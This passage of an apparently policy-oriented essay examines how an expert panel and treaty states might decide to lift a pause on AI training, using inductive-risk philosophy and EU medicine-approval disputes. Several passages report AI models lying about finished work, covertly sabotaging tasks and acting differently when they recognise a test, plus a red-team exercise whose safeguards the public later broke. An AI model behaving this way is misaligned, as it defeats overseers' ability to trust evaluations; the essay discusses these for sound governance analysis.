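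At a waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, officials put off the definitive risk analysis until after test burns. Neighbours feared that by then so much money would have gone into the plant that the government would have to approve it, whatever the analysis found. An AI panel could easily end up in the same position if it examined an application only after the company had built a data centre for the larger run.

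The 1996 committee also said that analysis can estimate how many people a decision will harm, but cannot determine whether a 30% lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15% risk for each of two people. The lesson for an AI treaty is that states should be heavily involved when the conditions are written and much less involved when the panel applies them.

### The argument from the costs of error

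Philosophers make the more radical objection that experts cannot avoid value judgements even when they stick to the evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

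Rudner also wondered how certain the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wanted to know why they thought that level of certainty was high enough, and whether they had consciously asked the question. An AI panel deciding whether to certify a training run would face a similar question. When it says the evidence is sufficient, it has already decided how bad wrongly resuming training would be compared with wrongly keeping it paused.

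In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) extends the argument to earlier stages of research. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Suppose researchers are testing whether a chemical causes cancer in rats. If they require a larger difference between exposed and unexposed rats before calling a result significant, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors at once.

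Scientists take similar risks when they record their data. In one of Douglas's cases, pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver from a study of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and disagreed about which showed cancer. Evaluators of AI systems also face borderline cases. If a model reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't, one evaluator may see an attempt to deceive and another a mistake. An evaluator who is more afraid of missing a deceptive model will probably count more of these cases as deception. Someone who sees only the final percentage can't tell how the evaluators classified them.

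### Questions that science cannot answer

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described a related difficulty in his 1972 essay *Science and Trans-Science*. He used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that sound scientific but that scientists cannot answer. One was whether a very low dose of radiation causes mutations, since a direct experiment to detect the expected effect with 95% confidence would need about eight billion mice. Another was the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident, since nobody could build a thousand reactors and run them for ten thousand years to count the failures.

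The probability that a much more capable AI system will escape human control is trans-scientific in this sense. It has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability, and the treaty is meant to prevent the experiment that would settle the matter. Experts can still have better or worse reasons for their estimates. Weinberg thought they had a duty in such cases to make clear where the science ended.

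Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, doubted that the line between technical and political questions is fixed in advance. In her 1990 book *The Fifth Branch*, she examined the scientific committees that advise American regulators and showed experts and officials negotiating over which issues counted as science. The outcome of such negotiations matters because it determines who gets to decide an issue. She found that scientific advice often worked best when both sides had some room to negotiate.

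A European dispute over a genetically modified potato illustrates how the line between safety and political questions can move. *Taking Reasoning Seriously* (Paskalev, 2012) reports that the European Food Safety Authority based its favourable opinion on two findings: that the potato was very unlikely to spread resistance to certain antibiotics, and that those antibiotics were not important in medicine. The World Health Organisation then classed the antibiotics as very important. The authority kept its opinion, arguing that one of the two findings was enough. Several governments challenged the authorisation in court.

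The authority may have been right that the remaining finding was sufficient, but it lost a good deal of credibility by changing the test after learning that the potato might fail. An AI panel could be tempted to do the same if a company passed nine of ten required tests after years of work.

### The reply that experts can just report probabilities

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's premise that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they can assign probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that the same hypothesis matters to many decisions with different stakes. A doctor deciding whether to give a child polio vaccine and a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey both want to know whether it contains live virus, but they should not require the same level of certainty, so no single verdict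 from a scientist could suit both.

The member states of an AI treaty are in the position of the doctor and the vet. Let B be the benefit of resuming training, L the loss from a catastrophe and *p* its probability. To a first approximation, a state that compares the average gain with the average loss should resume if B is greater than *p* times L, or equivalently if *p* is below B/L.

Now set B at 1 for two states and suppose that the panel puts the probability of catastrophe at 1 in 3,000.

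| | State that sets L at 1,000 | State that sets L at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Highest acceptable risk (B/L)** | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Average loss at a risk of 1 in 3,000** | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| **Decision** | Resume | Refuse |

The two governments agree completely about the evidence and still reach opposite decisions. A panel that issued a certificate saying only "safe" would have sided with the first state without telling either government it had done so. By refusing to certify, it would have sided with the second. States may also differ about the benefit. A state that set L at 1,000 but expected only a fifth as much benefit from resuming would accept a risk of no more than 1 in 5,000, so it would also refuse.

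The formula leaves out the possibility that waiting another two years would reduce the risk, and the danger that someone outside the treaty is training in secret. Some people would also refuse to put a number on human extinction. But a fuller calculation would contain more value judgements, so states would have even less reason to let a panel make them in private.

Jeffrey's proposal therefore has a clear advantage over a bare certificate. Rudner had already considered a similar proposal and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one, which again requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient. That objection seems hasty, because a scientist can state a degree of confidence without declaring the matter closed, and can report a wide range when the evidence is thin. The philosopher Gregor Betz later defended value-free advice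 along these lines, arguing that experts can hedge their statements until what is left, for example that a risk lies between two figures, is beyond reasonable doubt.

A range of 1 in 500 to 1 in 20,000 may be an honest estimate, but it includes risks that both states in the example would refuse and others that both would accept. Governments would press for a single figure, and the panel would have to choose how to produce one. Suppose half the panel's experts say 1 in 500 and half say 1 in 20,000. The ordinary average of the two probabilities is about 1 in 980, which is slightly too high even for the less cautious state. The geometric average, which many forecasters use to combine estimates of very different sizes, is about 1 in 3,200, and that state would resume. The choice between two statistical formulas could therefore determine whether training resumes, though few ministers would ever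 hear about it.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts critics' objections to Rudner's original argument but defends its conclusion for people who advise governments. These advisers have to put their results in a form others can use, and for practical reasons they cannot do this without value judgements. Douglas adds that scientists have great authority in public life, so they share responsibility for errors whose consequences they could foresee.

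The objections do not show that experts and politicians are doing the same job. Experts who report "1 in 3,000" leave governments far more to decide than experts who report "safe", even if some policy choices went into the number. The method the 1983 committee proposed can also make many of those choices explicit. A treaty could specify how to combine conflicting estimates and how to count borderline transcripts before anyone knows which choice would help which company.

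### Forecasts and findings

Finke considers two tasks that states might give an expert council on AI. One is an overall forecast, in which the council would estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe such as human extinction over, say, the next 25 years, both with the agreement in place and without it. The difference between the two estimates would determine whether the agreement continued.

The overall risk of catastrophe is the most relevant thing to ask the council about, but asking for it would hand the council most of the political decision. To produce one figure, the council would have to decide which harms count as catastrophic and how much each contributes. Finke's warning that governments would see a loss of sovereignty is about this kind of forecast. The forecast would also be trans-scientific, so governments would be giving up control in return for an estimate that no one could check.

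The other task is to judge solutions to specific problems that the states themselves consider central to safety. Finke compares this to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, a published list in which each problem has a recognisable solution, and sketches what might go on such a list for AI:

- a mathematical proof that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, or that the probability stays below a stated bound
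- a system above a given level of ability that produces nothing harmful when well-paid testers attack it for a fixed time
- a system above a given level of ability whose outputs researchers can explain completely from the concepts it uses internally

The states would keep more control this way, because they would choose the list. They would also need to trust the council less, since outsiders could check much of its work. However, solving a problem may not make a system safe. Finke does not recommend any particular one of these conditions or consider any of them sufficient alone. Many developers consider provable safety unachievable, and researchers have not agreed on what counts as a complete explanation. The attack test is the only one of the three that a panel could carry out today.

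### How much a passed test shows

Even that test would support only a modest certificate. Finke describes a 2025 exercise in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. They succeeded in many cases, but no tester succeeded in all ten cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people succeeded in every case within five days.

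If a panel had certified the system after the 3,000 hours, it would have accurately described what the testers had done, but governments would probably have taken the certification to describe what anyone could do. The difference matters because a system in general use faces far more attempts than any group of testers can make, and some attackers will have more time or better ideas.

Testing cannot easily rule out rare, dangerous failures, even without attackers. If a system fails none of *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that a dangerous failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for catastrophes, since evaluators cannot give a model real control of a power grid to see what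 it does.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation firm Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as lying about its work or secretly sabotaging a task. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests, and the 0.4% figure can't show how much.

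Testing is still useful. A failed test is often strong evidence, because one clear case of sabotage shows that a model is capable of it. A pass is much weaker evidence, but the panel would rely on passes to lift a pause. It would also have to reason from models trained below the limit to a model ten times larger that nobody had trained yet. Toxicologists face a similar problem when they extrapolate from high doses to low ones, but they have decades of experience with other chemicals.

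### Who should settle what

A panel can certify a finding if the treaty states precisely what must be true and independent experts with the same evidence would usually agree. If a judgement doesn't meet this standard, the panel can report it with its range and the members' disagreements, but should not turn it into a yes or no. The states have to supply the values needed to make a decision from such a report.

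| Question | Who should settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the model pass a named test, run as the treaty specifies? | Panel, in a certificate |
| Do the developer's defences against theft meet the agreed standard? | Panel, in a certificate |
| How likely is a catastrophe if training resumes? | Panel, as a range with reasons |
| Which tests are required, how long do they last and what is the pass mark? | States beforehand, with the panel's advice |
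| How should the panel treat borderline results, missing data and conflicting estimates? | States beforehand, with the panel's advice |
| What level of risk is acceptable, and for which harms? | States beforehand |
| Are the benefits and the effects on jobs and power acceptable now? | States, when they vote |

The acceptable level of risk is the item governments would most like to leave unspecified. If they published a figure such as 1 in 10,000, people would ask why any chance of extinction was tolerable. But if they leave it out, the panel will have to use its own figure, perhaps without noticing. Governments could make this easier by agreeing on the tests and pass marks instead, as long as they knew roughly what level of risk these implied.

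Fixed rules also create a danger that judgement would avoid, because a model might pass every listed test and still do something that alarms its examiners. The 1983 committee let assessors depart from its guidelines for unusual evidence, and an AI treaty could similarly let the panel withhold a certificate if it published its reasons. The experts would regain some discretion, but only to keep the pause in place, and a government that suspected them of political motives could check their reasons against the rules.

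## How does the European Union authorise a medicine?

The European Union has divided the scientific and political work of authorising medicines in roughly this way since 1995. A committee of experts gives an opinion on whether a medicine should go on sale, the European Commission (the EU's executive) drafts a decision, and the member states vote on the draft. The opinion is only advisory, but the rules on deadlines, giving reasons and deadlocked votes are far more detailed than anything in the AI treaty drafts, and officials have used them for decades.

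The EU calls this route the centralised procedure, and a single decision under it covers every member state. It is compulsory for several groups of medicines, including biotechnology products, medicines for rare diseases and new drugs for cancer or diabetes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) sets out the rules. A newly adopted reform will replace it, mostly from December 2028.

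### The committee's opinion

A company sends its trial results and manufacturing data to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in Amsterdam. The agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) has 210 days to give an opinion, or 150 if it agrees that the medicine is important enough for a faster review. The committee can have a laboratory test the product and can send inspectors to the factory without warning. If it asks the company for more information, the count of days pauses until the company answers, so the process often takes more than a year. If the committee misses its deadline, the company still cannot sell the medicine.

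Each member state appoints one member of the CHMP and one alternate for a renewable term of three years. The committee can add up to five more members to fill gaps in its expertise, for a maximum of thirty-two. The national members represent their countries' medicines regulators, but their governments may not give them instructions that conflict with their scientific task. They also may not have interests in the drug industry that could affect their impartiality.

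One member, the rapporteur, leads the assessment, usually with a second member as co-rapporteur. The committee must try to reach a consensus. If it fails, the majority's position becomes the opinion, which also includes the dissenters' views and reasons. On a full committee, seventeen members are a majority. The EMA publishes the dissents with the full assessment about two weeks after the Commission has decided, so the public may learn only then that the vote was close (EMA, 2025). The Commission and the governments receive the opinion and the assessment beforehand.

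The law sets the test in advance. The EU must refuse a medicine if the company has not properly shown its quality, safety or efficacy. Member states are responsible for the price and decide separately whether their health systems will pay. This division is fairly clean, but the committee still has to make value judgements. If a cancer drug extends life by two months but makes most patients very ill, the experts are the first to judge whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

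### The company's right to a second look

A company that disagrees with the opinion has 15 days to request a re-examination and 60 days from receiving the opinion to give its reasons. The CHMP then has 60 days to reach a final opinion. It must appoint a different rapporteur, and the company can ask it to consult an outside group of specialists.

The re-examination covers only the points the company raised and the data that were available the first time, so a company can't strengthen a weak application with results from a new trial. The same committee votes again, which makes re-examination a much weaker safeguard than an appeal to an independent body. It can correct a misreading of the evidence, but it probably won't help much if most members weigh the risks differently from the company.

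An AI treaty could copy the rule on evidence fairly easily. If a developer could keep adding test results during an appeal, the panel might never finish, and the evidence would keep changing while member states waited to vote.

### The Commission's draft decision

The agency has 15 days to send the final opinion to the Commission, which has another 15 days to draft a decision. The draft can depart from the opinion in either direction, but the Commission must then attach a detailed explanation of its reasons. In a 2002 case about an antibiotic in animal feed, an EU court held that reasons for setting aside a scientific opinion must be of at least comparable scientific quality.

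The member states normally have 22 days to comment in writing. In an emergency the chair can shorten this, usually to no less than five days. If a government's comments raise important new scientific questions that the opinion didn't address, the Commission must suspend the procedure and send the application back to the agency. This is a form of remittal, usefully limited because a government can't trigger it merely by disliking the opinion. But the Commission judges whether the question is new and important, which gives it some room to delay a decision it dislikes.

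After the states give their opinion, the Commission has 15 days to adopt the final decision. Without delays, these steps take at most 67 days from the CHMP's opinion.

An authorisation normally lasts five years, after which the agency reassesses the medicine and the renewal is usually permanent. For a serious disease without a satisfactory treatment, the Commission can authorise a promising medicine before the trial data are complete. That permission lasts one year at a time, and the company must finish its studies. Short permissions might also suit an AI pause that states lift in stages, though they would do less good because a model trained under a permission still exists after the permission expires, whereas a regulator can take a drug off the market.

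### How the member states vote

Each government votes through its representative on the Standing Committee on Medicinal Products for Human Use. A Commission official chairs the committee but has no vote. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets the general rules for such committees. EU officials call this system comitology.

In a written vote, a government that neither objects nor explicitly abstains by the deadline counts as agreeing, so a busy ministry can't block a medicine by failing to reply. Any government can stop the written vote and have the committee meet instead. The MIRI draft doesn't make clear how silence would be counted.

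The committee approves or rejects a draft by qualified majority, which requires at least fifteen of the twenty-seven member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population between them. Because approval and rejection need the same majority, a vote can fail to produce either. Suppose sixteen governments representing 60% of the population vote for a medicine, four representing 15% vote against, and seven representing 25% abstain. The supporters have enough states but too few people, and the opponents have too few of both. The legal term for this outcome is "no opinion".

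If the Standing Committee gives no opinion, the Commission can still adopt its draft on most subjects, unless a simple majority of states opposes it. It may not do so for decisions about human health, including those on medicines. For these, it can instead submit an amended version within two months or take the original to the Appeal Committee within one month.

The Appeal Committee also consists of member-state representatives, and governments can send more senior people to it. It votes by the same majority and must give its opinion within two months. It differs from the earlier committee mainly in what happens after a deadlock.

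| Vote on the Commission's draft | After the Standing Committee | After the Appeal Committee |
|---|---|---|
| **Qualified majority for** | Commission must adopt it | Commission must adopt it |
| **Qualified majority against** | Commission may not adopt it, but can amend it or appeal | Commission may not adopt it |
| **Neither** | Commission may not adopt it yet, but can amend it or appeal | Commission may adopt it |

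After two deadlocks, the Commission decides. Alzheimer Europe's *After Appeal Committee “no opinion” on lecanemab* (2025) reports that this happened in April 2025 with lecanemab, a treatment for early Alzheimer's disease.

The governments vote on the Commission's draft decision, which may be to authorise a medicine or to refuse it. If a qualified majority votes against a refusal, the Commission would still have to draft an authorisation and put that to a vote as well. The medicine stays off the market until an authorisation is adopted, just as AI training would stay stopped under a pause until its resumption was approved.

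The rules also allow the Commission to draft an authorisation for a medicine that the CHMP has rejected. The Commission could lawfully adopt the draft unless a qualified majority in the Appeal Committee opposed it, even if more governments voted against it than for it. It would still have to give scientific reasons good enough to survive in court and show that the medicine met the legal test. The preamble to Regulation 182/2011 also says that in sensitive areas, including consumer health, the Commission will avoid going against a predominant view in the Appeal Committee "as far as possible", which restrains it much less than a veto would.

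### What the 2026 reform changes

The European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of EU medicines law on 25 November 2026. EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines, reports in *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) that the law enters into force on 23 December and that most of it applies from December 2028.

The main change is that the procedure will be faster. According to Chambers' *EU reaches pharma package deal*, the agency will have 180 days for its assessment instead of 210, not counting clock stops, and the Commission's decision should take no more than 46 days. The European Commission's *Study on the experience acquired as a result of the procedures* (2020) found the existing timetable appropriate and difficult to shorten further. Legislators evidently disagreed, and it will be several years before anyone can tell whether the quality of assessments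 has suffered.

The reform also adds patients and health professionals to the CHMP. They may know better than a pharmacologist which side effects are tolerable, so including them makes some sense for a committee that weighs benefits against harms. In the final compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), the Commission selects them after a public call for candidates, so it helps choose some of the people who advise it.

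The reform keeps the basic division between the agency's opinion and the Commission's decision. It does not replace the separate comitology regulation, which contains the voting rules.

### How often the Commission follows the opinion

The Commission follows the CHMP's opinion almost every time, though there appears to be no complete official count. In 2024 the agency recommended 114 medicines for authorisation. At around a hundred opinions a year, the Commission could depart from one every year and still follow 99% of them. Known outright rejections, such as its rejection of the opinion on the liver medicine Orphacol, are much rarer than one a year, so the true rate is probably above 99%.

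This is good evidence that an advisory opinion can carry great weight in practice. The Commission has few doctors or statisticians who could redo an assessment, and it has to justify any departure from the opinion in detail. Agreeing with the experts is usually the easiest and most defensible choice.

It is much weaker evidence that experts and politicians would agree on a hard case, because most applications aren't controversial. Only 46 of the 114 medicines in 2024 contained a new active substance, and many of the others were versions or copies of drugs that doctors already used. Suppose that out of 1,000 opinions, no minister would dispute 980, and the Commission rejects five of the remaining twenty. The Commission would then have followed 99.5% of all opinions but only 75% of the contested ones, and a treaty drafter would want the second figure.

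The rate of agreement also leaves out some disagreements, because a company that expects a negative opinion can withdraw its application before the Commission has an opinion to follow or reject. The Commission's representatives may attend the CHMP's meetings, and the committee's national members come from regulators that also advise their governments, so the experts have a good idea of what the Commission and the states will accept. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show whether the experts judge every medicine strictly on the evidence or also consider what will be politically acceptable.

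The rate also leaves out disputes that end in agreement. In 2024 the Commission sent the file on Translarna, a medicine for muscular dystrophy, back to the CHMP. The delay mattered a great deal to patients, but a simple count would include only the final outcome. Even perfect agreement would not show that the committee's opinions were right, since the Commission would also be repeating any mistakes in them.

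The same voting rules apply to genetically modified crops, a more political subject. The European Food Safety Authority gives a scientific opinion, and the governments vote on the Commission's draft. By early 2017, they had never reached a qualified majority for or against authorising one of these products. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the working of committees during 2013*, the Appeal Committee usually deadlocked as well, and the Commission then adopted the measures.

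A count of how often the Commission followed its scientists on these crops would look impressive, but it would not show that the governments were split every time. The Commission became uncomfortable with this and in 2017 proposed changes to the Appeal Committee so that governments would take more responsibility for sensitive decisions. A request to resume AI training would probably resemble an application for a modified crop more than one for a new blood-pressure pill. Such requests would also be rare, perhaps one every few years, so there would be no long run of routine approvals to build trust before the first difficult one.

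### Three differences from an AI pause

The CHMP's opinion is advisory. The Commission must have an opinion before it can act, but the opinion need not be favourable, whereas a two-key design requires a certificate. The EU's record therefore shows how decision-makers treat experts they may lawfully overrule. They might not be as relaxed about experts who could stop them, and governments might fight much harder over appointments to a panel with a veto.

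When the member states deadlock, the European Commission, the EU's permanent executive, decides for them. It has a legal duty to act in the interest of the whole Union, and the European Parliament can dismiss it. Governments that lose can accept the result because they already accept the Commission's authority over thousands of other matters. Forty states that agreed to pause AI training would have no comparable institution. They could let the head of the treaty's secretariat break deadlocks, but the United States and China would probably refuse. Without an executive that everybody accepts, the treaty needs a fixed default for deadlocks.

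EU courts can also annul the Commission's decision. A company that the Commission turns down can sue in the General Court and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The judges check whether the Commission followed the procedure, gave adequate reasons and avoided obvious errors, but they don't repeat the scientific assessment. In 2013 the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to authorise Orphacol. Such rulings give force to the duty to explain a departure.

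International law has no ready substitute for the EU courts. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so a developer could not bring a case there, and a powerful government could decline to appear. When an EU court annuls a refusal, the medicine doesn't go on sale, because the Commission has to take a new decision. Negotiators could set up a tribunal for the treaty and sensibly give it the same limited power. It could cancel a badly reasoned refusal and order a new decision, while the pause stayed in force.

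## What happens when EU scientists and decision-makers disagree?

The European Commission almost always follows its scientific advisers on medicines, so the few open disputes are more informative than the thousands of routine approvals. Four went far enough to test the rules. Three were about medicines for people, and the oldest was about an antibiotic in animal feed.

| Product | What the scientists advised | Who disagreed or hesitated | What settled it | Time taken |
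|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Virginiamycin**, a feed antibiotic | No immediate risk, so no ban | National ministers, who banned it | A court upheld the ban | 4 years 2 months |
| **Orphacol**, for rare liver disorders | Approve | The Commission, which refused | A court annulled the refusal, and the Commission then approved it | 2 years 9 months |
| **Lecanemab**, for Alzheimer's disease | Approve, after first advising refusal | The governments, which deadlocked twice | The Commission approved it | 5 months |
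| **Translarna**, for muscular dystrophy | Do not renew | The Commission, which asked for another opinion | The Commission accepted the advice | 14 months |

The times run from the disputed opinion to the decision or ruling that ended the dispute. These cases are unusual, so they show how the rules work in a dispute but not how often disputes occur.

### Orphacol: the Commission against everybody else

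Orphacol is a cholic acid drug for two rare liver disorders, present from birth, that can kill babies without proper treatment in the first weeks or months of life. French hospitals had prepared cholic acid for individual patients since 1993. On 30 October 2009, the French company Laboratoires CTRS applied to sell Orphacol across the EU. It used a simplified route that lets companies submit published research instead of their own trials if doctors in the EU have used the substance for at least ten years.

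The General Court of the European Union describes a dispute over approving a medicine in *The General Court annuls the Commission’s decision refusing to grant a marketing authorisation* (2013). The CHMP, the EU's committee of medicines experts, recommended approval in December 2010 and again, in a revised opinion, in April 2011. In July the Commission drafted a refusal anyway. The member states sided with the experts, voting against the draft in the Standing Committee in October and in the Appeal Committee in November.

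The Commission could not lawfully adopt a draft that the Appeal Committee had rejected, but the rejection didn't put Orphacol on the market. In December the Commission sent CTRS a letter, which the company treated as a refusal and challenged in court in January 2012. On 25 May the Commission replaced the letter with a formal refusal. The company's lawyers, quoted in PharmaTimes' *EU Court throws out Commission “no” to orphan drug*, said the Commission did this on the eve of the hearing and only reworded its earlier text. The court no longer had to rule on the letter, so CTRS had to sue again in July. Even with priority treatment, the second case took almost a year.

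The General Court annulled the refusal on 4 July 2013. The Commission authorised Orphacol seventy days later, on 12 September, according to the court's later judgment in *Laboratoires CTRS v European Commission* (2015). Almost four years had passed since the application. France had allowed the capsules since 2007, so the delay probably harmed patients elsewhere most.

#### What the court decided

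Most of the argument was about what the law required CTRS to prove, and the court did not have to decide whether the CHMP understood liver disease better than the Commission. *General Court annuls decision of the Commission to refuse marketing authorisation* (2013), by Brick Court Chambers, lists three grounds on which CTRS won. A Brick Court barrister represented the company.

The Commission had argued that the use of medicines prepared in hospitals could not count as well-established use. The court held that it could, because the French use was systematic and well documented. The Commission had also argued that a company on the simplified route could not plead exceptional circumstances to excuse gaps in its data. The court disagreed, partly because the gaps had good explanations. Doctors had diagnosed only ninety patients by the time CTRS applied, and the CHMP had concluded that a controlled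 trial would be unethical because it could expose patients to serious liver damage or death. The Commission had not challenged that conclusion.

Finally, the Commission feared that approving Orphacol would undermine the EU's rules on children's medicines and its protection of innovation. The worry was reasonable in general, since a company that can rely on decades of hospital use has less reason to pay for trials. But the court found that it did not justify refusing approval.

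An AI treaty would produce disputes of this kind even if its technical panel made no scientific mistakes. If one condition for resuming training were three years of successful alignment research, the panel might count a year of work from before the pause began. A government could accept every finding about the research and still argue that the treaty doesn't allow that year to count. Computer scientists have no special skill at interpreting treaties, and a council of states would be tempted to choose whichever interpretation gave the result it wanted.

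CTRS also complained that the Commission had broken the rules on committee votes. The court had already annulled the refusal on other grounds, so it did not decide whether the Commission could get round two negative votes by issuing a reworded refusal. *Orphacol* (García Molyneux, 2013) notes that under the voting rules replaced in 2011, the Commission could amend a proposal that governments had opposed, submit it again or propose legislation, whereas the new rules do not specify what it must do after the Appeal Committee rejects a draft.

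In a two-key design, a certificate and a favourable vote would have been enough for approval. A third body delayed Orphacol. It wrote the draft decisions and controlled when they reached a vote. The secretariat of an AI treaty might have the same role, and could delay the resumption of training for months without a formal veto.

### Virginiamycin and the duty to give reasons

The leading case on departing from scientific advice, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed in low doses to make animals grow faster. Many scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people through food. Related antibiotics might then stop working against dangerous human infections.

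Denmark banned the additive virginiamycin, and the Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for an opinion. On 10 July 1998 the committee replied that the additive was not an "immediate risk" to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify the ban. It added that nobody could assess the risk fully without measuring how much resistance passed from livestock to people (Segnana, 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*).

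A week later Denmark submitted a study on live rats with new evidence that resistance could pass to people. The committee answered only that the study added nothing new. On 17 December the Council of the European Union, in which national ministers vote, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from animal feed. It called the ban an interim precaution that it could reconsider after further research.

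Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued the Council. The Court of First Instance (1999), now the General Court, refused to suspend the ban during the case, because economic interests could not outweigh public health. On 11 September 2002, it upheld the ban.

#### The court's test

The court held that scientific advice does not bind a public authority unless legislation makes it binding. But an authority that disregards the advice must give specific reasons, compare its findings with those in the opinion and explain why it departs from them. In the passage Segnana quotes, the court required the scientific level of these reasons to be "at least commensurate" with that of the committee's own.

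According to the court's press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted in *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals* (2002), the authority must carefully and impartially examine all the relevant aspects of the case, including the reasoning that led the committee to its conclusion. The court also accepted part of Pfizer's argument, agreeing that an authority may not ban a product based on conjecture or insist on zero risk.

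The Council passed this test largely by using the committee's own analysis. The committee had considered whether there was an immediate risk in Denmark, whereas the Council was responsible for the whole EU and worried about the long term. A minister could therefore believe that there was no immediate risk in Denmark and still consistently vote for the ban. Scientists had observed antibiotic resistance around the world, and the court called it a "virtually irreversible phenomenon". The Council also relied on three studies of the link between feed antibiotics and resistance in people.

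Paskalev reads the judgment as a check on whether the Council's conclusion followed from its premises. The judges did not assess whether the premises were true. This division of labour is useful because a judge doesn't need training in microbiology to notice a gap in an argument.

The court required the scientists to give reasons too. It held that the committee's brief dismissal of the rat study was not a scientific opinion, because the committee had given no reasons and had not followed its own procedure. An analysis by government representatives could not replace a scientific opinion, because they were not independent and did not publish their work.

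Even so, the court let the Council rely on the rat study, because the ministers already knew enough to understand it. On the same day, in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), it upheld the ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, although nobody had asked the committee for an opinion on it. The court said that authorities could act without such an opinion only in exceptional circumstances, but it excused the Council both times, so the duty to consult experts was less strict in practice than it sounds.

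### Why the ban survived and the Orphacol refusal did not

Both decisions were more cautious than the scientists had advised, so caution alone cannot explain why the Council won and the Commission lost. The main difference is what each institution was disputing.

The Council disagreed with its scientists about how much risk to accept while the evidence was incomplete. The court treats this as a political decision and intervenes only if the authority has made an obvious error or misused its powers. The committee's members had no democratic mandate, and the court wrote that "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." In the Orphacol case, the Commission disputed whether CTRS had met the legal conditions for approval. Judges decide for themselves what a legal condition means, so they gave the Commission much less discretion.

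The same distinction would matter if a technical panel certified training at 10²⁵ FLOP and the states voted no. The states might explain that the panel had assessed the risk over two years, whereas they were worried about irreversible damage. This would resemble the Council's argument about antibiotics. If they instead claimed that the panel had misread the condition on guarding model weights, they would be in the Commission's position, and somebody would have to decide who had read the treaty correctly.

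Negotiators could not copy the whole test, however. The court held that when an authority adopts a measure to protect health, it may depart from the scientific advice only to protect health. One purpose of the political vote is to let states refuse for reasons outside the panel's mandate, such as mass unemployment, and the court's rule would forbid this. A treaty could require states to give scientific reasons if they dispute the panel's finding, but let states that accept the finding give political reasons for voting no.

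Both cases also leave out the more dangerous kind of override, in which politicians allow something the scientists consider unsafe. The test would probably make such a decision hard to defend if the motive were economic. But the court was reviewing a ban, and it might have examined the Council's reasons more closely if the ministers had allowed virginiamycin against the committee's advice.

### Lecanemab: governments that could not agree

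Lecanemab appears to slow early Alzheimer's disease somewhat, but it can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. On 26 July 2024, the CHMP advised against approving it (the date is from a letter reproduced in Oruen's *Marketing authorisation for lecanemab for the treatment of early Alzheimers disease*). On 14 November, after a re-examination, the committee recommended the drug for a smaller group of patients that excludes people with two copies of ApoE4, a gene variant that makes these side effects more likely.

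According to Alzheimer Europe (2025), which campaigned for approval, the CHMP's members were still divided in November and decided by a majority vote. In January 2025 the Commission asked them to consider whether safety information that had appeared since November changed their opinion, and whether the measures for reducing the risks were clear enough to follow (EMA, 2025). In February the committee reaffirmed its opinion, this time by consensus.

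The governments then deadlocked twice. Neither the Standing Committee on 21 March nor the Appeal Committee on 7 April reached a qualified majority for or against the drug. Disputes seldom reach the Appeal Committee. Alzheimer Europe puts the number of referrals at fewer than ten in more than 3,500 procedures, or less than 0.3%.

The deadlock left the decision to the Commission, which authorised lecanemab on 15 April 2025 (Alzheimer's Disease International, *European Commission approves first disease-modifying treatment for Alzheimer’s disease in the EU*, 2025).

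The process took 152 days from the November opinion, compared with a normal maximum of 67. But 127 of those days passed before the governments first voted. The EU settled the matter only 25 days later because the Commission had the power to decide.

Under a strict two-key design, the same votes would have kept lecanemab off the market. The November opinion would have served as the certificate, but the two deadlocks would have blocked approval, and no rule would have set a date for another vote. This could have happened even if most of the reluctant governments had only abstained.

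If the July opinion had been final, lecanemab would have failed without any vote. The committee changed its answer after a revised proposal excluded the patients at greatest risk. Under a two-key design, an AI developer might similarly fail to get a certificate for training at 10²⁵ FLOP but succeed with a smaller increase in compute or stricter supervision. A panel that could only approve or reject the original request could not consider those alternatives.

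### Translarna: a drug that stayed on sale

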